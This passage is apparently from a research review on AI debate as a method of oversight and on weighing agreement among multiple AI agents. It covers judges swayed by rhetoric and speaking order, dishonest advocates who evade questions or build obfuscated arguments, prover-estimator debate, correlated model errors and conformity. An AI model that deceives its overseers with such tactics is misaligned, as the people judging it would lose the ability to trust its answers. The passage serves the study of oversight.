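The estimates for the individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None was statistically significant, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the technique changed the verdict of at least one of six language models and moved none the other way, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect.

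The published figures imply that judges found the culprit about 51% of the time, with or without the rhetorical techniques. Average accuracy stayed the same because the techniques helped the right side as often as the wrong one. An advocate trained to win would have reason to use them on either side. But judges who are close to guessing are probably easy to sway, and rhetoric might matter less where the evidence is clearer.

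Recognising a technique gave judges only limited protection. After ruling, 55% of the judges of manipulated debates reported noticing bias, but so did 49% of those whose debates contained none. The 88 judges who correctly named the manipulated side had ruled for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. They may have resisted the technique, or they may have been more willing to call a side biased after rejecting it. They were no better than the others at finding the culprit (52% compared with 51%). Familiarity with the technique made no difference, and the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

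Judges whose explanations relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest, but nearly all of those explanations came from the two stories judges found easiest. Liu and colleagues suggest directing judges' attention to physical evidence, perhaps with a checklist, though nobody has tested whether a checklist would help.

### Order, length and evasion

Judges in the same study were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The design can't show that speaking order caused this gap, which Liu and colleagues call a substantial order effect, because that side spoke first in every debate about two of the stories and second in every debate about the other two. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% on the first pair of stories and 51% and 29% on the second. The second pair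 may simply have been harder. Running each story in both orders would have separated the effect of order from the difficulty of the stories.

Carro and colleagues' earlier work had pointed the other way, to a possible advantage for the second speaker.

Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which model judges favoured answers because of their position, or because of their length even when the extra text did not improve them. They also published, but did not analyse, the verdicts of the six models they had used to select debates, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the four plain debates, the models chose the first speaker in 9 of 24 verdicts, while people did so in 51 of 72. The models' 24 verdicts are too few to show that models favour the second speaker, but they give no sign that models share people's apparent preference for the first.

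The models differed greatly in how they reacted to rhetoric. Each model judged 32 debates in which a rhetorical technique favoured the side it had rejected in the plain version. GPT-5.4 switched to that side in 23 of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro in only four. When the rejected side became longer, the six models together switched to it in 25 of 48 cases. These counts exaggerate the effects because the researchers kept only debates that had swayed a model. A model that rarely changes its verdict can still be a poor judge. Gemini, for example, was wrong in two of the four plain debates and hardly ever changed those verdicts, even when the technique favoured the right side.

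The usual remedy for order effects is to have a model judge the debate twice, swapping the order of the advocates the second time, and to accept its verdict only if it is the same both times. If the verdict changes, order decided it, and the system can call another adjudicator or return "not enough evidence". Human adjudicators would remember the first reading, so half of them should read each version.

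Swapping the order of the speeches removes an advantage but doesn't make the judge more perceptive. If order had caused the gap between 63% and 41%, showing each version to half the judges would have produced an accuracy of 52%. Swapping also works best when advocates write at the same time. If they take turns, a program has to run the whole debate again in the other order, because rearranging the speeches would put replies before the points they answer.

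Word limits are the simplest protection against verbosity, but a tight limit can leave no room to clear up an ambiguity. A longer speech may also win because it contains more reasons, which isn't an error.

Advocates can also mislead a judge by evading questions. In the OpenAI physics debates, which began with little structure, Barnes and colleagues found that the dishonest side could often avoid the weak part of its case. In one debate about a melting iceberg, it pretended not to understand a question and replied with a new one. Judges lost track of which objections the advocates had answered, and even very capable, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not rule reliably. The researchers therefore moved to rounds that each focus on one claim and one objection.

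Dishonest advocates also broke problems down incorrectly, then made statements that were each true but led to the wrong answer. Checking the statements one by one would not have exposed the mistake.

### When a few fact checks make verdicts worse

In a small experiment with Llama models, letting the judge check a few facts produced a similar failure. The debates were about three fictional worlds, each with a page-long description that only the advocates could read. Two copies of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 argued for three rounds over questions such as whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened one country's economy. The judge was either another copy of that model or an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

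After the debate, the judge could ask a separate model whether the description supported particular statements from the transcript. That model had the description and could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows how often the dishonest advocate won.

| Questions allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
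| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

Both judges did worst with two questions, when their error rates were 7.5 percentage points higher than with none. For the 70B judge, that meant about 30 wrong verdicts in 318 debates instead of six. The perfect score with 20 questions doesn't show that many questions are better than none, because it comes from only 39 debates, in which a judge with no questions would have made less than one error on average.

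The experimenter read the debates in which the checks turned a right verdict into a wrong one. For the 70B judge, about 60% of these mistakes began with a misleading answer from the checking model about something the honest advocate had said. In one case, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text confirmed the payment and did not mention a dispute, so the right answer was "not addressed". The checking model answered "no", which made an essentially accurate statement look false.

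In about 80% of its mistakes, the 8B judge instead checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest advocate, received a "yes", and gave that side too much credit. For example, a judge making this mistake might confirm that Hera was married to Zeus and then rule that she is the god of marriage.

A better checking model would prevent many of the misleading answers, and a stronger judge might choose better questions. The increase in errors may also depend on how easy the debates were. The 70B judge was right 98% of the time without any information about the worlds, perhaps because the correct answers tended to be more specific. In the published example, the correct answer gives a figure for lost revenue and the wrong one gives no figures. Because the judge made so few errors unaided, checking facts could raise its accuracy only slightly but could lower it a lot. On harder questions,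 the same checks might help more often than they mislead.

More generally, a judge may treat a few checked facts as a fair sample of each side's case. In Khan and colleagues' debates, the advocates could see which quotations the program had verified and could argue about what those quotations proved. Here the checks came after the last speech, so neither advocate could point out that a confirmed fact was irrelevant. Letting the advocates respond to the results before the verdict would be an easy way to test whether this matters.

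### Arguments too large to check

Unlimited fact checks would not help if nobody could tell which fact to check. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) uses the term "obfuscated arguments" for this problem, which Barnes had met in the debate about two water pipes. In such a debate, both advocates know that the conclusion of a long argument is false, but neither can find the few flawed steps.

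A simple example uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test shows that it is not prime, so it is the product of smaller numbers, but nobody knows what they are. Suppose the dishonest advocate picks a number $X$ and argues that RSA-2048 has no factor below $X$ and none above it. One of these statements must be false, but the honest advocate can't tell which without finding a factor, which is far beyond any known method. If the honest advocate guesses, the dishonest one can split the chosen range in two and make the same argument again.

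The chance of finding a flaw by luck falls quickly as an argument grows. If each claim depends on ten others and the debate goes three levels deep, there are 1,000 possible endpoints. If only one of them contains a flaw, a debate that follows a single path at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it.

A judge that rejected every long argument that nobody can fully check would also reject true conclusions. A dishonest opponent can claim that a long, correct argument must contain a mistake but that it can't say where. To the judge, the correct argument then looks almost the same as a dishonest one, because nearly every step it checks in a dishonest argument is right too.

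Barnes and Christiano think a judge could probably recognise the trick in the RSA example, because everyone knows that factoring is hard. Their physics debates worried them more. When they wrote out honest arguments for comparison, each reached about 30 steps before it was half finished. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to favour the honest side. If 30 independent steps are each 99% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is only $0.99^{30}$, or 74%.

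An expert's real reasons for a belief may be short, but they often rest on concepts and experience that a layperson lacks. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* argues that a model's own reasoning may likewise be brief, while the version a person could check is too long to write out. Debate was meant to avoid writing it all out by exploring only the disputed parts, but this works only if the honest advocate knows which part to dispute.

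Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for flaws or robust enough to survive several mistakes. They believed many important decisions have neither kind of argument. They thought arguments with hard-to-find flaws were possible for every physics question they had studied, but had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. It is also unknown how often a trained model would make such arguments.

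### Prover-estimator debate

The most developed reply comes from Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. They no longer require the opponent to find the flaw. One agent, the prover, argues for an answer, and the other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true. The debate goes as follows:

1. The prover says whether the claim is true, and the estimator gives a probability that it is.
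2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right. It then splits the claim into subclaims whose answers would settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A program draws a set of answers using those probabilities and works out whether they make the claim true. It pays the prover if the estimator's earlier probability was wrong in the direction the prover named.
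5. The prover chooses a subclaim, and the process repeats until the subclaim is simple enough for a person to judge.

Let $p$ be the estimator's earlier probability for the claim, and let $v$ be 1 if the drawn answers make the claim true and 0 if they don't. Let $s$ be $+1$ if the prover said "too low", $-1$ if it said "too high" and 0 otherwise. In each round the prover receives

$$\text{stake} \times s\,(v - p),$$

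and the estimator loses the same amount. In the last round, $v$ is the person's ruling. The prover also receives a small opening payment if its answer matches one drawn from the estimator's first probability.

Consider a dishonest argument with ten subclaims that must all be true. One is false, and neither agent knows which. The estimator can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. This fits its initial view that the claim is false, so the prover gains nothing from the first comparison. Each subclaim now has a probability of 0.9. If the prover picks one, says that 0.9 is too low, and a person then judges it, the prover gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once:

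$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.$$

The false argument earns nothing on average, although nobody has found the flaw.

An honest prover can do better if it knows the answer to every subclaim. When the estimator gives a true claim a low probability, the prover follows the subclaim on which the estimator is most wrong. Eventually the estimator must either contradict its earlier probability or have its estimate tested against the person's ruling. The stakes rise each round so that the prover's gain at that point outweighs any earlier losses.

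### What the proof assumes

The honest prover's argument must also be stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim's answer has at most a chance $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, then

$$P(\text{the conclusion is wrong}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon,$$

and a smaller $\rho$ means a more stable argument. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies do. Overturning the majority requires overturning a quarter of the favourable studies, which gives $\rho = 4$. An argument with ten steps that must all be right has $\rho = 10$, because the estimator can put a 10% doubt on every step and reject the conclusion entirely. Mathematical proofs tend to have this form, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking them by computer instead.

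Under these conditions, with $d$ rounds of splitting, they prove that an honest prover can expect at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ against any estimator. They also prove that for any prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that limits its average payoff to

$$\frac{P(\text{the prover's answer is right})}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ can be as small as desired if the estimator uses enough computation. A prover that gives more false answers therefore has a lower limit on its payoff. The limit doesn't depend on the argument being stable, so an unstable argument can lose even when it is right. The method gives up some true conclusions to avoid rewarding false ones.

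Stability also determines how quickly training could work. The researchers estimate that the difference in reward between honest and dishonest play is on the order of $1/\rho^d$. With $\rho = 4$ and three rounds, that is $1/64$. With ten subclaims and $\rho = 10$, it is $1/1{,}000$, no better than choosing subclaims at random.

The amount of computation the estimator needs is a more immediate obstacle. The upper bound on it includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, though the actual computation needed may be lower than the bound. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists but gives no practical way to find it, because its procedure requires the true answers. Training would have to find the estimator some other way, and the paper reports no experiments with language models.

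The first version of the paper also had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. The July 2026 version corrects the definition and the proof. The results concern average rewards across many questions, so they don't guarantee that any particular debate ends in the right verdict.

Finally, the proof assumes that the person rules correctly in the last round. Debaters have less room for rhetoric over a single small claim than in a six-speech debate about a theft, but a person can still misjudge the claim, and people who share a misconception will misjudge it in the same way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list such systematic human errors among the problems their method does not solve.

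## Shared errors and shared phrasing as signs of unreliable agreement

Language models learn from much of the same text, so several agents can make the same mistake for the same reason, often in the same words. When five agents agree, an adjudicator has to work out how many separate reasons there are to believe them.

### What five matching answers are worth

Suppose five agents rule on a claim, each is right 80% of the time, and all five answer "true". The likelihood ratio compares the probability of this result if the claim is true with its probability if the claim is false. If the agents make their mistakes independently, the ratio is

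$$\frac{0.8^5}{0.2^5} = 4^5 = 1{,}024.$$

Someone who started with even odds should now be 99.9% sure that the claim is true.

Now suppose there is a 30% chance that all five agents repeat one shared answer, perhaps because they learned it from the same web page. The shared answer is also right 80% of the time. Otherwise the agents answer independently, as before. Then

$$P(\text{five "true"} \mid \text{true}) = 0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.8^5 = 0.2400 + 0.2294 = 0.4694,$$

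$$P(\text{five "true"} \mid \text{false}) = 0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.2^5 = 0.0600 + 0.0002 = 0.0602,$$

and the ratio is $0.4694 / 0.0602 \approx 7.8$. A single agent gives a ratio of 4 and two independent agents give 16, so these five agents are worth less than two independent ones. Most of the damage comes from the second equation. Five independent agents would almost never all be wrong together, so when they are, a shared answer is nearly always the reason.

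| Chance that all five share one answer | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the claim is true, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,024 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 143 | 99.3% |
| 10% | 18 | 94.9% |
| 30% | 7.8 | 88.6% |
| 100% | 4 | 80.0% |

Even a 1% chance that the agents share an answer removes most of the strength of the evidence, and adding agents doesn't restore it. With a 30% chance of sharing, ten unanimous agents give a ratio of only 5.3. This is because ten independent agents would seldom all agree, so a shared answer is the more likely explanation.

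In this example, a four-to-one vote for "true" gives a ratio of 64 and is better evidence than a unanimous vote, because the dissent shows that the agents did not all repeat one answer. This result depends on the example's assumption that the agents either all repeat one answer or all answer independently, whereas real agents can share a mistake in groups of three or four. But it shows why an adjudicator shouldn't automatically trust a unanimous panel more than a divided one.

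### How often models share errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often different models choose the same wrong answer. They used published results from two leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on standard tests. HELM had 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and a leaderboard run by Hugging Face had 349 models and 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both had answered wrongly and counted how often the wrong answers matched.

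When two models both answered a HELM question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers. The researchers' regression for HELM predicted that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both missed. Coming from the same company added only two percentage points. On Hugging Face, company and architecture mattered more than accuracy. Replacing weak models with strong ones may therefore reduce a panel's mistakes but make the remaining ones harder to correct by vote.

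These figures don't prove that the models learned the same falsehoods. Wrong options are rarely equally tempting, so even students who had studied separately would often choose the same one. Accurate models also miss mainly the hardest questions, which may have the most tempting wrong options. The measure is no use for true-or-false claims, because two agents that are both wrong must give the same answer. Researchers instead have to count how often agents are wrong about the same claims.

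When many models give the same "wrong" answer, the answer key or the question is sometimes at fault. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) examined 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a test with more than 12,000 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same "wrong" answer. For six of the seven, the answer key was mistaken or the question had more than one right answer. Near-unanimous disagreement with a key can therefore be a good reason to check it.

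Shared errors can weaken a vote among newer models, as a benchmark on Colombian law shows. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions without internet access. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate, at 90.5%. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

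The majority vote beat 11 of the 15 models and scored almost ten points above their average of 74.6%, so Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting does not help is too strong. Someone who didn't know which model was best would have done better using the vote than picking a model at random. But the vote fell far short of what 15 independent models would achieve. If each were right 74.6% of the time, their majority would be right at least 98% of the time.

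The hardest questions in the benchmark suggest several causes of shared errors. Some questions referred to a government resolution that the models hadn't received, and one depended on a court ruling from after their training. Models also tended to pick a concrete answer when the right option was "none of the above" or "both". A false belief common to all the models would produce the same pattern of votes, but the remedies differ. Supplying the missing document could correct every model at once, but it wouldn't fix a tendency to avoid "none of the above".

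Unanimous answers were still right at least 95% of the time on this test, since all 15 models were right on 95 questions and all 15 were wrong on only five. But the models were unanimous on only about a third of the questions, probably the easiest third.

### Why a larger jury may add little

A panel of judges has the same problem. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested small models on whether a solution to a problem was correct, with the reference answer in front of them. If each of $K$ judges is wrong with probability $\epsilon$, and the average correlation between their errors is $\bar\rho$, the variance of the share of wrong votes is

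$$\frac{\epsilon(1-\epsilon)}{K}\left[1+(K-1)\bar\rho\right].$$

The variance keeps falling as the panel grows if the judges' errors are uncorrelated, but with a correlation of 0.5 it never falls below that of two independent judges.

The researchers formed all ten possible three-judge juries from their five best judges. The juries scored between 88.82% and 89.61%, and the best judge alone scored 89.55%. The best jury's lead of 0.06 points over that judge is smaller than the margin of error. All five judges came from two families of models, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, so every jury had at least two members from the same family. A more varied jury might have done better. Some of the shared errors may also be mistakes by the program that marked the verdicts, since a wrong mark would make every judge that answered correctly look wrong.

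The formula understates the problem in the five-agent example. With a correlation of 0.3, the five agents are equivalent to about 2.3 independent ones by the method Batra and colleagues used to count effective voters. By the likelihood ratio of 7.8, they are equivalent to only about 1.5. The estimates differ because the formula describes votes in general, while the likelihood ratio describes a unanimous vote, when the agents are most likely to have shared an answer.

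An adjudicator that shares the agents' mistakes can't correct them. Kim and colleagues had models judge other models, using each judge's own answers as the answer key. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company.

### Three sources of shared phrasing

The wording of a debate transcript may show why agents agree, which a count of their votes cannot. Suppose five agents all write that a claim about Hera is false because "Hymenaeus led the wedding procession". One agent may have written the phrase first and the others copied it, all five may have learned it in training, or each may have found it in a reliable book about Greek religion.

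Copying is the easiest of these to detect. If a shared phrase appears in all five opening answers, the agents did not get it from one another. If only one agent used it at first and the others adopted it later, their repetition adds no evidence by itself. They may still have checked the point, but the adjudicator needs some sign of that, such as a new fact or an answer to an objection.

Comparing the opening answers can't rule out common training as the cause of shared phrasing, because copies of a model may produce the same sentence without any contact. In *TRACE*, a proposal for recording the reasons behind a model's decisions, Chang and Chang (2026) argue that a model tends to produce familiar continuations that reinforce one another. They call this region of its possible output the "modal basin", and write that agreement among several samples from it "may be a property of the basin, not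 of the world". The argument is theoretical, and the paper reports no experiment that measures how often this happens.

One way to test for a learned phrase is to reword the claim and put it to new copies of the agents. For example, "Which deity did Greeks invoke at weddings?" avoids both "god" and "marriage". If the agents' answers change even though the meaning hasn't, their original agreement depended on the wording. Bradley tried a more extreme version with GPT-4o by removing the question and asking the model to choose from the list of answers. On one of the nine problems, it still confidently chose the same wrong answer, so its preference for that answer couldn't have depended on the question.

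Rewording a claim is better at exposing unreliable agreement than at confirming reliable agreement. The self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues found suggest that a model with a settled false belief will repeat it however the question is phrased. Rewording can also change the claim. For example, using "goddess of marriage" would remove the ambiguity that made the Hera claim difficult.

Agents that quote the same accurate source, such as a court ruling, should use the same words, and an adjudicator shouldn't distrust them for it. The adjudicator should instead check whether each agent can give its own grounds, such as a passage it found or a calculation it did. If they all cite the same ruling, the adjudicator can read it and judge how reliable it is. Five quotations of the ruling still count as one source, as do two articles that rely on the same press release.

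Different grounds for the same answer suggest independent agreement only if the grounds can be checked. Batra and colleagues found that many agents settle on a new answer before writing their reasons, so different explanations may be different ways of defending a copied answer. A document or calculation is harder to invent than an explanation, at least if somebody checks it.

### Conformity, persuasion and second thoughts

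Comparing answers before and after a discussion shows whether an agent changed its answer, but not whether its peers caused the change. To separate the possible causes, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, asked the same agent to reconsider under three conditions: seeing nothing from its peers, seeing only their answers, and seeing both their answers and their reasoning. The main experiment used five copies of GPT-4o and 1,040 questions on which they had disagreed, giving 5,200 opening answers.

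The agents changed 37% of their answers without seeing anything from their peers. Of the 3,277 answers they kept, they switched 960 to a peer's answer when they saw the other answers without reasons. The researchers call this "strict conformity". The agents changed another 487 only after also reading their peers' reasoning, which looks more like persuasion.

| What the agent saw before it switched | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to another wrong answer |
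|---|---|---|---|
| Peers' answers | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Peers' answers and reasoning | 146 | 166 | 175 |

Agents that responded to reasons did not end up right more often than agents that followed a vote. The agents that changed their answers only after reading the reasoning went from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right. So even a good method for distinguishing persuasion from conformity wouldn't tell an adjudicator which changes to trust.

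Agents' accuracy depended heavily on how many of their peers were right. In a separate test, the researchers used the answer key to control what each agent's four peers had answered. Agents were right 14.0% of the time when one peer was right, 61.2% when two were and 89.2% when three were. Agreement after a discussion may therefore mostly repeat information already in the opening votes.

Over all 4,900 questions, including those with no initial disagreement, the majority was right 77.35% of the time whether agents reconsidered alone or read their peers' reasoning. Exchanging reasoning corrected 107 majority answers and made another 107 wrong, while using 57% more tokens. The experiment covered a single round between copies of one older model. The rate of spontaneous changes varied widely elsewhere, from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus, so the 37% rate doesn't carry over to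 other agents.

An agent may also adopt the majority's answer in public without believing it. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examines models' internal activity and reports that agents that yield to the majority still represent the premise they started from. The private answer was hard to find, because where the reading was taken mattered. In 1,000 cases where a coordinator told an agent which letter to report, a reading taken as the agent stated the letter never ranked the agent's preferred answer first. Most adjudicators can't inspect a model's internals, so their best alternative is to ask each agent privately for its answer before the discussion.

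Collecting those answers early is important. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), one round of debate removed nearly all disagreement, and by the third round every wrong decision was unanimous. Replacing one vote with a verifier's corrected some errors before the debate but none after it. Most of the disagreement disappeared because agents reconsidered and saw each other's answers, and the full debate had only a small additional effect. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) reports a less extreme result. Agents initially disagreed on 1,963 questions, and by the third round they unanimously agreed on a wrong answer to 23.9% of them. A system that stops as soon as everyone agrees would accept all of those wrong answers.

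### Measuring overlap in words and meaning

A program can search for shared phrasing in long transcripts. The simplest method counts the words or short sequences of words that two texts share. BLEU and ROUGE, which researchers often use to compare a model's text with a reference, work this way. A basic version divides the number of words found in both texts by the number found in either, the same ratio that Wan and colleagues used for facts.

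"Hera is the goddess of marriage" and "Hera is not the goddess of marriage" contradict each other but share six of their seven distinct words, a word overlap of 0.86. "Zeus's wife presides over weddings" makes nearly the same point as the first sentence but shares no words with it, so their overlap is zero.

Embedding measures are better at recognising paraphrases. They compare lists of numbers that represent meaning, as AgentAuditor does with reasoning steps. The usual score, cosine similarity, is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. But embeddings register negation poorly, so they may also give the two contradictory sentences about Hera a high score.

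Neither kind of measure shows where a phrase came from or whether it is true. Texts on the same legal subject resemble each other even when one misstates the law. In the Colombian benchmark, Manrique and colleagues compared models' written answers with experts' answers using BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning. The models' average scores all fell between 0.699 and 0.717, although their accuracy on the multiple-choice questions ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%.

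Common phrases can inflate scores for shared wording. Nearly anyone who writes about Hera will use the words "goddess" and "marriage", and agents often repeat the wording of the question. A shared mistake or unusual phrase is better evidence that the agents did not reach their answers independently, just as a teacher suspects copying when two students make the same odd mistake, but not when both are right. A useful measure would therefore give extra weight to phrases that are rare in other discussions of the subject, and ignore words from the question or from documents that all the agents received.

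### Equal answers with unequal reasons

Agents can also agree on an answer while giving different reasons for it. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) gives an example in which three agents correctly recommend the drug atropine for a patient with a slow heartbeat, but give three incompatible accounts of how it works. At most one account can be right, so at least two of the agents reached the right answer from a false premise, which a vote count would not show.

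Wang and Yang measured differences in reasoning among agents that had voted for the majority's answer, using three copies of Qwen2.5-72B on two sets of medical questions. Their method splits each agent's reasoning into steps and compares every step with the other agents' steps. A pair of steps scores −1 if a separate model detects a contradiction. Otherwise, the score is the cosine similarity of the steps' embeddings. The method then takes the highest score for each step and averages these scores.

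After one round of debate, contradictions between the matched steps fell from 10.4% to 3.5% on MedQA and from 14.4% to 5.4% on MedThink-Bench. Similarity also fell slightly, from 0.801 to 0.787 on MedQA and from 0.801 to 0.769 on MedThink-Bench, though it should have risen if the agents had settled on the same reasons. The researchers call this drop in contradictions without a rise in similarity the consistency illusion.

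The drop in contradictions is the less well supported of the two findings. After the debate, no two agents gave the same answer on about 15% of the questions in each test, so the researchers couldn't score those questions. They were probably harder, and leaving them out makes the agents look more consistent. When the researchers assumed the worst possible result for every missing question, contradictions were more common after debate than in independent voting. The finding that the reasoning was less well aligned held under the same check, but on MedQA the original change was too small to distinguish from zero.

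Agreement for different reasons isn't necessarily a bad sign, either. Among the 50 correct answers with the lowest alignment on each test, Wang and Yang classed 23 on the first test and 18 on the second as "complementary reasoning", meaning that the agents reasoned differently but did not contradict each other. They treat this as a severe failure. For an adjudicator weighing an agreement, it could be the best result available, since two compatible arguments are less likely to share a mistake than one argument repeated twice. Agents cited conflicting facts in only two of the 50 answers on the first test and one on the second. The alignment score is low whether the reasons are complementary or conflicting, so someone has to read them to tell which they are.

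The researchers' proposed remedy requires agents to state a claim, name a medical fact that supports it, and say whether they agree with specific claims by the others. With this format, similarity rose during the debate from 0.835 to 0.912 on MedQA and from 0.836 to 0.914 on MedThink-Bench. Accuracy was 2.4 points lower than in ordinary debate for Qwen on both tests and 6.0 points lower for Llama on a smaller sample, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

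Some of the increase in similarity may come from agents repeating the claims they are responding to. Removing the format's labels from the text reduced the effect by only 6–10%, but doing so would leave the repeated claims in place. More similar reasoning could therefore be a sign of more copying. The format is still useful to an adjudicator, who can check a named fact.

### Using the transcript to challenge a majority

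*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) tried to turn signs like these into a rule for overriding a majority vote. Three agents from different companies (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) answered 1,754 questions from six tests, then debated for two rounds. They ended split two to one on 686 questions, and the minority was right on 175 of those.

For each split, the system describes the debate with 22 features. Ten cover the agents' behaviour, such as how often they changed position and how often they endorsed each side's reasoning. Four describe the votes. GPT-4o supplies the other eight after reading the transcript without the answer key:

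- whether the minority introduced new evidence
- whether the minority found an error in the majority's logic
- whether the majority's argument has a logical gap
- whether the majority is an echo chamber, its members repeating one another
- how many agents switched sides without a substantive reason ("blind followers")
- a score from 1 to 5 for the minority's reasoning
- the same score for the majority's reasoning
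- the difference between the two scores

A program built from many small decision trees uses the features to estimate the probability $p$ that the minority is right, and overrides the vote if $p$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. For each test, the researchers chose the $\tau$ that most improved accuracy while preserving at least 95% of the correct majorities.

| Method | Overrides that helped | Overrides counted as harmful | Change in accuracy |
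|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.16 points |
| GPT-4o reads the debate and decides | 70 | 94 | −1.37 |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +1.71 |
| Minority Sentinel without GPT-4o's eight features | 32 | 7 | +1.43 |
| Only GPT-4o's eight features | 17 | 7 | +0.57 |

GPT-4o recovered more correct minority answers than Minority Sentinel did, but it overrode the majority far too often. He, Qiao and colleagues attribute this to blind spots that GPT-4o shares with the debating agents. It may also be because GPT-4o lacked Minority Sentinel's training and carefully chosen threshold. The comparison would have been fairer if GPT-4o had been allowed to override the majority only when it was very confident.

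Some of the overrides counted as harmful may have been harmless. The researchers' totals assume the majority was right whenever the minority was wrong, but both can be wrong, as with the TriviaQA overrides. If both were wrong in at least 24 of the 94 overrides counted as harmful for GPT-4o, its overrides would have helped at least as often as they hurt.

Minority Sentinel's true gain in accuracy is probably smaller than the reported one. The system improved accuracy on all six tests, but He, Qiao and colleagues chose each threshold using the same predictions on which they measured the gain. A threshold high enough to prevent every override would have left accuracy unchanged, so the search was almost certain to avoid a loss. With one threshold for all six tests, the best gain was 1.08 points. The researchers acknowledge the risk of overfitting, especially on the smaller tests.

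The system's results also provide little evidence about repetition itself. The count of blind followers was the fourth most used feature, after three that compare how often agents endorsed each side. But all eight of GPT-4o's features together improved the result by only five questions out of 1,754. The published comparisons don't isolate the echo-chamber feature, and that feature records GPT-4o's opinion that a majority repeats itself rather than measuring how many phrases its members share.

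### A plausible but untested sign

No published study seems to have tested directly whether agents that share more phrases are more likely to give a wrong verdict. There is good evidence that models share errors and that agents adopt one another's answers, and both could produce shared phrasing. But an easy question with one standard explanation could also produce it. If most shared phrasing comes from easy questions, agents that use the same words may be right more often than average, and giving their agreement less weight would make the verdicts less accurate.

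A fair test of whether shared phrasing signals an unreliable verdict would compare only unanimous verdicts, so that differences in the vote couldn't explain the result. Researchers would measure overlap in the agents' opening answers separately from overlap that appeared during the discussion, since only the second kind can come from copying. They would also need to compare questions of similar difficulty, perhaps estimating difficulty by asking unrelated models the same questions beforehand. If verdicts with more overlap were still wrong more often, shared phrasing would be a useful warning.

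Until someone runs such a test, an adjudicator should look for where a shared phrase came from. If it first appeared in one agent's message and the others added nothing, their agreement counts as one opinion. If it came from a document, the adjudicator should check the document. If neither explanation fits, the adjudicator can reword the claim and put it to a different model. This takes little effort, though the two models may still share the mistake.

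## Hedging and stated confidence as signs of unreliable agreement

A transcript may also show how sure the agents are. A hedge is a word or phrase that marks uncertainty, such as "possibly" or "it seems". If five agents rule that a claim is false but three of them write "probably", an adjudicator has to decide whether those hedges should count against the verdict.

A model may write "probably" because it is unsure and might answer differently if asked again, because it learned in training to sound cautious about everything, or because the question is open, as when historians disagree about a date. Only the first reason bears directly on whether the answer is right. A model trained to sound cautious hedges right and wrong answers alike, and an open question calls for a verdict of "not enough evidence".

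### Counting hedges

A program can count hedges with a word list. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses one list for hedges, such as "might", "perhaps", "unclear" and any word beginning with "seem" or "appear", and another for confident words, such as "clearly" and "definitely". The program ignores a match if a negation comes just before it, so "not clearly" doesn't count as confident. Lists like this would still wrongly count "Hera appears in the Iliad" as a hedge and miss "I am not certain".

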